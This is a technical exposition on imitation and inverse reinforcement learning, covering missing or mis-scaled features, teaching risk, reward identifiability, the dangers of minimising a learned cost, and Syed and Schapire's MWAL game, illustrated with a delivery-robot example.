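A synthetic task that extends the fork example to many states shows more clearly how OVI differs from DAgger. The expert could be following any of roughly 2^{|S|} optimal policies, where |S| is the number of states. Viano and colleagues tracked the gap in total reward and the total variation distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's. OVI's gap closed much faster than DAgger's, but its distance from the expert didn't fall at all. DAgger's distance fell steadily because it was learning the expert's arbitrary choices one state at a time. The bound from the previous section, which guarantees close costs when trajectories are close, would therefore not explain OVI's success.

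### What the class has to contain

The table summarises tasks with more than one step and unknown transitions. "Yes" means that some algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in the logarithm of the class size, the horizon, 1/ε and log(1/δ), as long as the class contains the function in question. OVI's bound also includes the logarithm of the number of actions. In one-step tasks the value function is the reward, and a class containing it is enough even offline.

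| The class contains | Offline | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes (OVI) |
| The value function of every policy the learner may produce | Yes (SPOIL) | Yes (SPOIL, without using the queries) |
| The expert's policy | Yes (cloning) | Yes (DAgger) |

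## When the true cost depends on features the learner lacks

A guarantee for linear costs depends on a list of features, which an engineer chooses by guessing what the expert cares about. If no weighted sum of the features equals the true cost but one comes close, the guarantee weakens by an amount we can calculate. If the engineer leaves out a feature that matters, the learner can match the expert exactly on every listed feature and still do much worse on the true cost.

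### Costs that are almost linear

Suppose that some cost in the learner's class is within η of the true cost at every state-action pair:

c_true(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + e(s, a), with |e(s, a)| ≤ η.

The gap to the expert then has two parts,

J(π; c_true) − J(π_E; c_true) = w · Δ / (1 − γ) + ⟨e, d^π − d^{π_E}⟩ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is again the difference in feature expectations. The first part is at most the worst-case gap δ_C, which the learner can estimate. The second is at most η times the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, divided by 1 − γ. Each measure sums to one, so these differences add up to at most 2, and

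J(π; c_true) − J(π_E; c_true) ≤ δ_C(π, π_E) + 2η / (1 − γ).

With η = 0.01, the extra term is 2 when γ = 0.99 and 0.2 when γ = 0.9. If costs lie between 0 and 1, it is always 2η times the largest possible total cost, or 2% of it in both examples. More demonstrations and training can reduce δ_C, but they don't affect the extra term.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, call η the representation error of the features. Their theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which grows with the inverse square of the tolerance ε minus 2η/(1 − γ). If ε is 3 and the subtracted term is 2, the remaining tolerance is 1, so the sufficient number is nine times what it would be with exact features. If the term is still 2 but ε is 2 or less, the theorem gives no number.

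The extra term reaches its full value of 2η/(1 − γ) only if the learner and the expert never visit the same state-action pairs, and the linear cost is too low on all the learner's pairs and too high on all the expert's. If the absolute differences between the occupancy measures add up to 0.5 instead of 2, the extra term is a quarter as large.

But the condition is demanding, because the linear cost has to be accurate at every pair, including those that no sensible policy visits. Moulin and colleagues object to the corresponding condition for SPOIL's value functions for the same reason. They note that an error of this kind would add a term of the same order to their bound, but they left the result out because they consider the assumption too strong to be interesting. They would prefer to require accuracy only where the expert goes, but given earlier negative results they are not optimistic.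 A linear cost may, for example, be exact on every street the courier uses and wrong in an underpass that she avoids because it floods. If flooding isn't a feature, the robot may treat the underpass as a quick, empty route.

### A robot that can't hear itself

Suppose the courier also cares about noise. The true cost now weights travel time at 0.4, near-collisions at 0.2 and noise at 0.4. The robot still has only the first two features, and its cost class is the simplex over them. The table uses γ = 0.9. Policy L drives loudly but otherwise matches the expert. The last row is policy C from earlier, assuming it saves time by driving loudly.

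| Policy | Travel time | Near-collisions | Noise | True cost per step | Worst-case gap the learner calculates | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 | 3.2 |
| C, driven loudly | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.54 | −1.0 | 2.6 |

L is 0.32 worse than the expert per step and 3.2 worse in total, but it passes every test the learner can run, because these tests compare only travel times and near-collisions. More demonstrations only strengthen the evidence that these two features match. The loud version of C is even more misleading, because under the simplex it appears to beat the expert by at least 1.0 when it is actually 2.6 worse.

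The bound from the previous subsection still holds here, but it is too large to be much use. Noise adds between 0 and 0.4 to the cost of each step. Adding the same constant to every cost leaves the gaps unchanged, so we can centre this range on zero and take η = 0.2. The extra term is then 4, and L's gap of 3.2 is 80% of that.

The courier's recordings may well contain evidence about noise, for example in her choice of streets, but the learner discards that evidence when it reduces each run to two averages. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* cites this loss of information as part of the reason traditional apprenticeship methods can fail to imitate an expert well.

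### Teaching risk

How much damage can missing features do? Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, answer this with a quantity they call the teaching risk. A matrix A converts the k true features into the ones the learner observes. For the robot, A keeps the first two numbers and drops the third. Some changes v in the true features satisfy Av = 0, so the learner can't detect them. In this example, they are the changes in noise alone. If w is the vector of true weights, scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is

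ρ(A; w) = max { w · v : Av = 0, ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1 }.

The risk is 0 if the learner's features can express the true cost and 1 if they are unrelated to it. The robot's true weights have length 0.6, so the scaled vector is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and the risk is 2/3.

Suppose the learner matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε, as measured by its own features. Haug and colleagues prove that the true gap, in either direction, is then less than

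ε / σ(A) + ρ(A; w) · diam.

Here diam is the largest distance between the true feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a change perpendicular to every undetectable change. In this formula, feature expectations are discounted sums, not multiplied by 1 − γ.

The proof divides the difference between learner and expert into a perpendicular part and an undetectable part. The perpendicular part has length less than ε/σ(A), because A multiplies its length by at least σ(A). Since w has length 1, this part changes the total cost by less than ε/σ(A). The undetectable part has length at most diam, and by the definition of ρ it changes the cost by at most ρ times its length.

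For policy L, the first part is zero. The undetectable part is 0.8 of noise per step, or 8 in total. This gives 2/3 × 8 × 0.6 = 3.2, which is exactly L's gap. The 0.6 undoes the scaling of the weights. The theorem uses diam instead of 8 because the bound must hold for whichever policy the learner finds. With three features between 0 and 1, diam could be as large as 17.3, and the bound would be 6.9.

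Haug and colleagues also show that better demonstrations can't solve the problem and can make the learner's worst case worse. Five cells lie in a row, with rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner observes only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal expert goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average reward of 0.75. A learner that goes left and alternates between the first two cells matches the expert's expectations for the feature it observes, but averages −0.75. If the expert instead alternates between the third and fourth cells, she averages only 0.25, but the worst deterministic policy that matches her averages −0.25.

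Haug and colleagues prove that if the risk is positive and the expert is optimal under the true reward, the expert's policy looks suboptimal under every non-zero reward the learner can express. A learner that knew its expert was optimal could take this as a sign that a feature is missing. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite town the set is a polytope, and a policy at one of its corners can be optimal for a range of weights, so the expert may still look optimal under a reward the learner can express.

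### Adding the right feature

The teacher can reduce the risk by giving the learner another feature, which adds a row to A. For a robot, this could mean adding a sensor. A microphone would reduce the delivery robot's risk from 2/3 to 0.

The learner doesn't need every true feature separately. Suppose the robot starts with near-collisions alone, which gives a risk of 0.94. Adding either travel time or noise reduces the risk to 0.67. Adding their sum as a single feature reduces it to 0, because the two have equal weights in the true cost.

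By the same logic, the ideal feature is the true reward, but a teacher who could supply that would not need demonstrations. Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher choose from a fixed list. At each step, their algorithm, TRGREEDY, adds the feature that lowers the risk most, and the learner then trains again.

They tested TRGREEDY on 20 × 20 grids with 100 true features and a list of 70 random features to teach. Across 100 experiments, it did clearly better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training for every candidate feature, which takes far longer. In separate tests with randomly chosen views, the learner's performance varied less as the risk fell. Learners with a high risk often did well too, so the bound is usually pessimistic.

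The main limitation is that the teacher has to know the true weights to calculate the risk. This is realistic if the teacher is an engineer who can write the cost down but can't install every sensor, but not if people use demonstrations because nobody can write the cost down.

### Features on the wrong scale

A feature can also be present but scaled too small to have much effect. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee implicitly assumes that the learner knows the right scale for each feature.

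Suppose an engineer divides the near-collision feature by 100 in the earlier two-feature cost with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The true cost is still linear, but its weight on near-collisions becomes 40, far outside the unit ball. A robot with the expert's travel time and an unscaled near-collision score of 0.6 instead of 0.2 differs from her by only 0.004 in the scaled feature. A learner that assumes the weights lie in the unit ball calculates a worst-case gap of 0.04, but the true gap is 1.6. The teaching risk is zero because no feature is missing. The problem appears in the other term of the bound by Haug and colleagues, which divides any measured mismatch by σ(A) = 0.01 and so multiplies it by 100.

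Neu and Szepesvári tested sensitivity to features on a 10 × 10 grid whose reward was a weighted sum of five features. The learner received ten 100-step trajectories from an optimal policy. Neu and Szepesvári compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm with their own methods, which adjust the reward weights by gradient descent until a near-optimal policy for that reward reproduces the expert's actions. The natural-gradient version corrects each step so that progress doesn't depend on how the reward is parameterised. In one test, they transformed the features with a random invertible matrix, which keeps the true reward linear in the features. In another, they added random errors of up to half of each feature's largest value, so the true reward was in general no longer linear.

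| Features | Max-margin | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Mixed by a matrix | 0.070 | 0.026 | 0 |
| With random errors | 0.247 | 0.138 | 0.016 |

The numbers are average squared differences between the learned and the expert's action probabilities, so they don't measure the gap in true reward. This measure favours the gradient methods, which minimise it directly, but Neu and Szepesvári scored the max-margin algorithm on the best policy it found in 100 iterations. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for max-margin in the last row. Still, random errors made max-margin about five times worse, while the natural-gradient error stayed small. The gradient methods use the expert's individual actions, which can correct the weights even when the features are poor.

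### Watching an expert whose actions are hidden

A learner that sees only the expert's states has the same problem if the true cost depends on actions. Suppose the robot can sound a horn at any step without affecting where it goes. Each use costs 0.4, and the courier never sounds it. A robot that follows her route and sounds the horn at every step visits the same states she does, but its total cost is 4 higher. Kidambi and colleagues point out that no learner can avoid this without further assumptions. If two sequences of actions produce the same states, recordings of states can't show which one the expert prefers.

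In the notation of the teaching risk, the matrix A drops every feature that depends on the action. The robot knows what the horn does but not whether the courier objects, so exploring the town doesn't help. Moulin and colleagues' guarantee for learning from features alone covers state-only recordings as a special case, but only when the true reward depends on the state alone.

*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) rules the problem out by assuming that the cost depends only on what the learner observes. Its algorithm, FAIL, trains one policy per time step, in order. Each policy chooses actions that lead to observations resembling the expert's, as measured by a class of functions that must contain the expert's value function. These functions don't take the action as an input, so they can't detect the horn.

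Some actions can be detected from the changes they cause in the state. Kidambi and colleagues note that their method extends to costs that depend on a state and the one after it. If the state includes speed, hard braking appears as a sudden drop, and the cost class can include a penalty for it. An engineer could also add the noise level to the recorded state, which would reveal when the horn is used.

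### A longer list of features

One precaution is to include every feature that might matter. With weights from the simplex, going from 3 candidate features to 300 only about doubles the number of demonstrations needed at 95% confidence, according to the formula for estimating feature expectations. The same change takes about 200 times as many demonstrations with the unit ball, because errors in different features can add up. Letting a neural network construct the cost, as in GAIL, removes the need to list features but gives up the formula for the worst-case gap.

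Recent experiments suggest that extra features do little harm. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate another agent's reward from its behaviour. In a continuous task, adding two or five features whose true weights were zero gave scores of about −132 and −131, both better than the baseline. Fixing three weights at 1, when their true values were 8, 3 and 8, also did little harm, with a score of −130. The data exercised these three features least, and the method already gives such features little influence. Each test used only three random seeds.

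The delivery robot shows why one shouldn't rely on this. The courier is always quiet, so noise would barely vary in her recordings and would look unimportant. Noise becomes important once the robot adopts a policy that raises it from 0.1 to 0.9.

Engineers can also let a model propose the features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) allows features written by hand, learned from data, or derived by a language model from a description of the task. Using a model saves work, but the method still assumes that the list contains the features that matter. For a delivery robot, a language model might well suggest noise, but it would be less likely to suggest that one customer's dog is afraid of the robot's lights.

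### Copying the actions as well

Behavioural cloning does not need the features that the true cost depends on. If the policy class contains the courier's policy, or one close to it, a robot that copies her closely will be about as quiet as she is.

An example from Moulin and colleagues shows what a learner gains and loses by giving up the features. The learner chooses once among five actions, whose values on a single feature are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its squared feature, so she takes one of the two extreme actions 94% of the time. The policies usually used for cloning can only make actions steadily more or less likely as the feature rises, so none of them can copy her closely.

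The expert and a learner that picks uniformly at random both have an average feature of 0. If the reward is linear in the feature, their average rewards are therefore equal, and the learner doesn't need to copy the expert. But if the true reward is the square of the feature, the expert earns 3.8 on average and the uniform learner earns 2.0. A learner that compares policies only by their average feature would accept the uniform policy in both cases.

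Cloning also fails when the recordings omit something the expert acted on. The courier might take a detour only when a customer has phoned to say that a baby is asleep. Without a record of the calls, the robot can at best match how often the courier takes the detour, but it can't tell which days call for it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to estimate how much information of this kind might be missing and how much it could matter, so that an analyst knows how far to trust the data. It gives each recorded run a hidden variable that stands in for everything relevant that the recording lacks, without trying to reconstruct the missing facts.

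### Asking the expert

If the courier is available, the robot can ask what she would do in a noisy lane and copy the answer, as DAgger does. This again requires no features, but it takes up her time and needs a policy class that can represent her answers.

Questions can also be about the cost. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with features that are on the robot's list but whose weights the demonstrations leave unclear. Its model of the demonstrator has a number for each feature that describes how carefully she attended to it. If that number is near zero, her demonstrations contain almost no information about the feature's weight. The method aims to identify such features and request new demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* has the same goal but uses people's choices between pairs of behaviours. If noise were on the robot's list, either method might reveal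 that the courier cares about it, but neither can target a feature that isn't on the list.

Comparisons could still reveal that a feature is missing. Under any cost that is linear in travel time and near-collisions, two runs with the same totals for both are equally good. Suppose the robot shows the courier 20 such pairs, each with a quiet run and a loud one, and she prefers the quiet run every time. If she had no preference, this would happen about one time in a million, so the feature list must be incomplete. Unlike a test based on demonstrations, this one works even if the courier's own driving is far from optimal, as long as she judges runs by the true cost. However, the robot doesn't know that it should vary noise, so it has to try many ways of matching her travel time and near-collisions. Somebody also has to put up with the loud runs, and the engineer can't tell from the courier's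 answers alone which sensor to buy.

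## The gap between matching the expert and minimising the true cost

If the robot has every feature it needs and matches the courier perfectly, its total cost is 3.8, while policy C's is 2.8. If C is the best policy available, the robot's gap to the optimum is its gap to the courier plus her gap to C. An imitation guarantee limits only the first gap. The second, here 1.0, depends only on the courier, so more demonstrations and longer training don't change it. To get closer to the optimum than that, the robot would have to beat her, and the proof with two worlds and a fork showed that no general method can do so from demonstrations alone.

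But many algorithms also produce a learned cost. An engineer might treat this cost as a description of what the courier wants, stop using the demonstrations, and have the robot minimise it. Whether this helps depends on how much the courier's behaviour reveals about the true cost.

### Many costs explain the same behaviour

It reveals little, even if the courier is optimal in every state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. For discounted costs, the compatible ones are exactly those of the form

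c(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ] + A(s, a),

where V is any function of the state, and A is zero for the expert's actions and at least zero for all others. To see that such costs are compatible, follow the expert from state s. The terms in V cancel from one step to the next, which leaves a total of V(s). Deviating once adds A(s, a), which is never negative, so no deviation pays. Conversely, if the expert is optimal under some cost, we can take V to be her value function and A to be the extra cost of one deviation, and the formula holds.

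The simplest choice is V = 0 with A = 1 for every action the expert avoids. This choice is available whenever one can observe the expert's actions. It is the surrogate loss of behavioural cloning written as a cost, and it contains no information about why the expert acts as she does. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives the reward version of this example.

Changing V while keeping A fixed is called potential shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) showed that it preserves the optimal policy. Suppose V rises by 1 on the north bank of a river and stays the same on the south bank, with γ = 0.9. The cost of crossing to the north then falls by 0.9, the cost of each further step there rises by 0.1, and the cost of crossing back rises by 1. For a robot that starts in the south, the discounted sum of these changes is zero in the long run, whatever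 it does. Raising V by the same amount everywhere only adds a constant to every cost.

An expert who randomises can reveal more about her costs if we know why she randomises. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that she balances low cost against high entropy, a measure of how random her choices are. She takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−Q/λ), where λ is known and sets how random she is. The formula for compatible costs keeps V, but A becomes −λ ln π_E(a | s), which we can learn from the demonstrations. With 50 states and four actions, there are 200 unknown costs. The policy supplies three independent numbers per state, or 150 in total, leaving the 50 values of V undetermined.

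This model can also let a learner beat the expert. If the expert goes left at a one-step fork 80% of the time and λ = 0.5, then under the model going right must cost 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69 more. A robot that always goes left therefore saves 0.14 on average compared with her. But if she goes left out of habit and left is the worse road, a robot that relies on the same inference will do worse than she does.

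### Minimising a learned cost outright

On the delivery example, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reached a margin of zero, with a mixture of policies that matched the courier exactly at a total true cost of 3.8. The last cost it constructed had weights (−1, 0), which reward slowness. An engineer who kept only this cost and had the robot minimise it would get policy A, whose true cost is 4.4. If the robot could also circle the block for the whole run, with a travel time of 1 and near-collisions at 0.2, minimising this cost would make it do that instead, at a true cost of 6.8.

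The first cost the algorithm constructed mainly penalised near-collisions, and minimising it gives policy C, which has a lower true cost than the courier. Minimising another learned cost from the same run raises the true cost, and the learner has no data it could use to choose between the two.

Averaging the learned costs doesn't solve this. Let w̄ be the average of the weights w₁, …, w_K from the game between a policy player and a cost player. For any fixed policy π,

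K w̄ · [ μ(π_E) − μ(π) ] = Σ_k w_k · [ μ(π^k) − μ(π) ] − Σ_k w_k · Δ_k.

The first sum is the policy player's regret against π. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the cost player's regret against weights of zero, which lie in the unit ball. If both regrets grow more slowly than K, the most by which any policy can beat the expert under w̄ tends to zero as K grows. The courier is therefore almost optimal under the average learned cost, however far from optimal she is under the true cost. When A, B and C are the only policies, no cost except zero makes her optimal, so w̄ tends to zero.

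### A reward that works as a classifier

In an Arbital post that helps explain this, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reads Abbeel and Ng's learned reward as a classifier. He calls the expert Hugh, the classifier Eva and the learner Arthur. Eva can tell Hugh from Arthur by any feature on which they currently differ, even one that has nothing to do with what makes Hugh's behaviour good.

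In Christiano's example, Hugh, the expert, plays a video game and sometimes collects a star, which Arthur, the learner, cannot learn to do. Eva, who tries to tell the two apart, may settle on the rule that anyone who collects a star is Hugh. Arthur then trains to collect stars and may score very few points, even if he could have scored as many as Hugh. Abbeel and Ng avoid this case by assuming that the learner can optimise any linear reward as well as the expert can. Christiano suggests instead that Hugh look at what Eva has learned, stop collecting stars, and let her train again.

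He also writes that Abbeel and Ng's framework will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that the linear features can measure. That is true of a mixture that matches the expert's features, though not of every policy the algorithm finds, since the list in the delivery example contains C. An engineer who inspected the list might pick C, but she would be using her own knowledge that fast and safe deliveries are good.

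### Low error in training, high cost in use

A learned cost can be nearly correct on the expert's steps and still be unsafe to minimise. Suppose the courier spends 0.1% of her steps in a hospital car park, where each step has a true cost of 1 because delivery vehicles block the ambulances. The learned cost is 0 there and exact everywhere else, so its average error over her steps is 0.001. A robot that minimises it will go to the car park and stay there. If the robot starts nearby, its learned cost is close to 0 but its true cost is close to 10, compared with 3.8 for the courier.

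Fluri and colleagues address this mismatch between training error and the result of optimisation in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A short calculation gives its size. Let e be the average absolute error on the training data, and suppose every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction p of those data. No single error can then exceed e/p. The policy that minimises the learned cost may look better than it is by e/p per step, and the truly best policy may look worse by the same amount, so the distance from the optimum is at most

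2e / ( p(1 − γ) ).

With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, a guarantee of 0.5 requires an average error of at most 0.000025. If some pairs never appear in the data, p is zero and no average error is small enough.

One can instead measure the error across all policies. *STARC* (2023) defines distances between reward functions that bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a learned reward at a small distance from the true one is safe to optimise in the same environment. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. But computing it requires the true reward, and demonstrations from one expert generally don't determine how the true reward ranks the other policies.

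### Pessimism about unfamiliar places

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a learned cost can be safe to minimise without being accurate everywhere. Two conditions are enough. The learned cost ĉ must never be below the true cost, and for some near-optimal policy π, the values under the two costs must differ by at most ε on average at each step. If π̂ minimises the learned cost to within ε′, and π is within ε̄ of the true optimum, then

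J(π̂; c) ≤ J(π̂; ĉ) ≤ J(π; ĉ) + ε′ ≤ J(π; c) + ε + ε′ ≤ J* + ε̄ + ε + ε′.

The first step uses the condition that ĉ is never too low, and the third uses its accuracy for π. (Zhao and colleagues state the result with 2ε̄.) The car park breaks the first condition because its learned cost is too low. Raising that cost to 1 would keep the robot out and leave the calculated cost of the courier's own rounds almost unchanged.

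The algorithm applies this kind of pessimism by adding a penalty where data are scarce. If the data are full expert runs of H steps in a problem with |S| states, and rewards are bounded by 1, it needs at most on the order of H³|S|²/ε² runs, up to logarithmic factors.

This guarantee covers planning with a learned reward, but it doesn't close the courier's gap to the optimum. The algorithm estimates the whole set of compatible rewards, one for each choice of V and A. It guarantees that each estimate is close to the exact reward for the same V and A, but someone still has to choose V and A. The set also contains only rewards under which the expert is optimal, so the second gap is zero by assumption. If the courier isn't optimal, pessimism may keep the robot off better streets because she never used them.

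Lazzati and colleagues object that the guarantee needs data gathered by a policy close to the expert's. They instead estimate two sets of rewards. With high probability, one lies inside the compatible set and the other contains it. Even with little data, every reward in the inner set makes the expert exactly optimal, but the two estimates need more data to get close to their targets.

### A closed bridge

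Researchers often learn a cost so that it can transfer to new places, but a cost that is merely compatible with the expert's behaviour may not transfer. In the river example, potential shaping lowered the apparent cost of driving onto the bridge by 0.9, and a higher cost on the north bank offset this reduction. Suppose the bridge closes, so that the same action leaves the robot where it was. If the learned cost depends only on the state and the action, the robot receives the 0.9 reduction at every attempt and never reaches the cost that offsets it. Over an effective horizon of 10, these reductions total 9, so the robot may keep trying to drive onto the closed bridge.

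*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a result of this kind for many models of expert behaviour. These models predict the same behaviour when reward is moved between possible next states without changing its average under the training dynamics. With such a model, there is no guarantee that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward under any other dynamics. Similarly, if a model predicts the same behaviour after potential shaping, there is no such guarantee when the discount factor changes.

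A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Changes to V that leave the expert's policy unchanged in one town usually alter it in a town where the same actions lead to different places. Cao and colleagues prove that if two entropy-regularised experts have the same reward but sufficiently different transitions or discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. The constant is harmless because it changes every policy's total equally.

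Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this result is fragile when demonstrations are finite. Their example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the expert acts at random, and the negated reward explains her behaviour perfectly. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. The reward can then be identified if both experts' policies are known exactly, but both experts are still nearly optimal under the negated reward. In a third environment, an agent can stay in the good state or leave it, and always returns from the bad state. An agent with the negated reward leaves the good state whenever it can. Without the entropy term and with γ = 0.9, it earns 5 on average, while the best policy earns 9.5.

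Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with angles that measure how different two sets of transitions are. When the angles are large enough, a reward learned from two experts transfers with a bounded loss to any dynamics. A single expert is enough for small changes in the dynamics, such as slightly slower traffic.

If the engineer can choose where the courier demonstrates, she can get by with fewer demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the available environments to roughly estimate the reward weights, then repeatedly request a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the worst loss over the available environments shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless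 of how many environments there are. This is faster than 1/√n because the loss in their smooth model is proportional to the square of the error in the weights. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The theorem assumes a linear reward and an expert who is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If the expert doesn't meet that assumption, an error proportional to her suboptimality remains, so a new environment doesn't remove the second gap either.

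### A game in which the learner can win

Syed and Schapire object that Abbeel and Ng's theorem guarantees the learner will do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. They address the second gap by assuming that the sign of every feature's weight is known, which for costs means that the weights lie in the simplex.

They treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a mixture ψ of deterministic policies, and an opponent chooses the cost weights. The payoff is the learner's saving over the expert. As with the worst-case gap over the simplex, the opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on one feature, the one where the learner saves least. The value of the game is therefore

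v* = max_ψ min_i [ μ_i(π_E) − μ_i(ψ) ] / (1 − γ).

The value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for the chosen weights, which costs no more than the expert's. For the robot, C saves 0.1 per step on both features and no mixture saves more on travel time, so v* = 1.0.

A planner can't write the whole game down, because there is one column for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), never needs to. With costs in place of rewards, it works as follows:

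1. Give each of the k features a weight of 1.

2. Divide the weights by their sum, and find a policy that is nearly the cheapest under the resulting cost.

3. Calculate how much this policy saves per step on each feature, compared with the expert. Call the saving x_i.

4. Multiply the weight of feature i by β^{(x_i + 2)/4}, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), and return to step 2.

5. After T rounds, output an equal mixture of the T policies.

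Since β is below 1, features on which the learner does well lose weight relative to the others. The robot starts with weights (½, ½), under which C has the lowest cost. C saves the same amount on both features, so their relative weights don't change and the algorithm picks C in every round. The final cost is 2.8, compared with 3.8 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

If C were unavailable, the algorithm would first choose A, which is slower than the courier. The weight on travel time would then rise to about 2/3, where A and B cost the same, and the algorithm would approach a mixture of five parts A to one part B. That mixture is 0.067 per step worse than the courier on both features. The value of the game is negative here because the robot's options include neither her policy nor anything as good, a case the theorem excludes.

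The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

J(ψ; c_true) ≤ J(π_E; c_true) − v* + ε.

The proof uses two facts. In every round, the lowest-cost policy under the current weights saves at least v* under those weights, because v* is the least the learner can save when it moves second. The multiplicative update keeps the average of these savings close to the average saving on the worst single feature. So the mixture saves almost v* on every feature, and therefore under any weights in the simplex, including the true ones.

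If every calculation is exact and the cost is exactly linear, T ≥ 81 ln k / (2(ε(1 − γ))²) rounds and m ≥ 18 ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² expert runs are enough. Errors in planning, estimating features, cutting off runs and representing the cost as linear all reduce the usable part of ε. For the robot, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 11,200 rounds and 31,500 runs. Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires about 7,000 runs for the same problem. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of runs is smaller only when there are more than nine features. The difference can then be large, because their bound grows with ln k, while Abbeel and Ng's grows with k ln k.

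The learner also needs to know the transitions. Syed and Schapire sketch a version of their method that estimates them from the expert's runs and treats every action she rarely took as leading to a dead end. Like other pessimistic methods, it misses improvements in states she didn't visit.

### What knowing the signs is worth

The improvement v* comes entirely from knowing the sign of each feature's weight in the true cost. If the engineer includes every feature with both signs, lowering one copy raises the other by the same amount, so v* = 0 and the theorem guarantees only that the learner matches the expert.

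Suppose she knows that near-collisions are bad but isn't sure about travel time, perhaps because some customers need time to get to the door. An equal mixture of A and C has the courier's travel time and 0.05 fewer near-collisions per step, so it is never worse than the courier and may be better. The theorem still doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the true cost might depend on travel time alone.

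A wrong sign can make the learner worse than the expert. If the true weights were (−0.6, 0.4), so that slow deliveries were better, C's total cost would be 0.2 higher than the courier's. The mixture that matches her features would still have the same total cost as the courier.

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in a driving simulator with three lanes and three speeds. The features recorded speed, collisions and leaving the road, and their signs marked speed as good and the other two as bad. The "fast" expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions, while the "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

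| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both drivers' behaviour, including their faults. MWAL halved the fast expert's collisions. Slowing down would have avoided more collisions, but the true reward might depend only on speed, in which case the learner would have done worse than the expert.

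In the last row, MWAL had no demonstrations. Syed and Schapire set the expert's feature expectations to zero, so the algorithm looked for the policy with the best worst-case reward. On every measure in the table, it drove as it did with the bad expert's demonstrations, so those demonstrations seem to have added no information beyond the signs. Whether the result is an improvement also depends on the signs. If the bad expert wanted to hit cars, as in Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" style, MWAL failed to do what he wanted.

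### Rankings and comparisons

An engineer who can't state the signs of the weights may be able to get them from the courier's judgements. Suppose the courier judges by the true cost and says that her own deliveries are better than A's and better than B's. Her answer about A means that travel time has a positive weight, because A differs from her only in being slower. Her answer about B means that near-collisions have more than a quarter of that weight, because B is 0.1 faster but has 0.4 more near-collisions. Both weights are therefore positive, and C is better than the courier under every cost consistent with her answers. No number of demonstrations could have shown this.

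Real judgements contain mistakes, so methods for learning from ranked demonstrations usually fit a reward to the rankings with a probability model. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring one run to another is 1/(1 + e^{−D}), where D is the difference in their total rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory behind two such methods, T-REX and D-REX, which gives a sufficient condition for doing better than the demonstrators but doesn't guarantee recovering the rewards under which the best policy is optimal. The methods also need strict preferences, so they don't apply to two couriers who are equally good overall but specialise in different districts.

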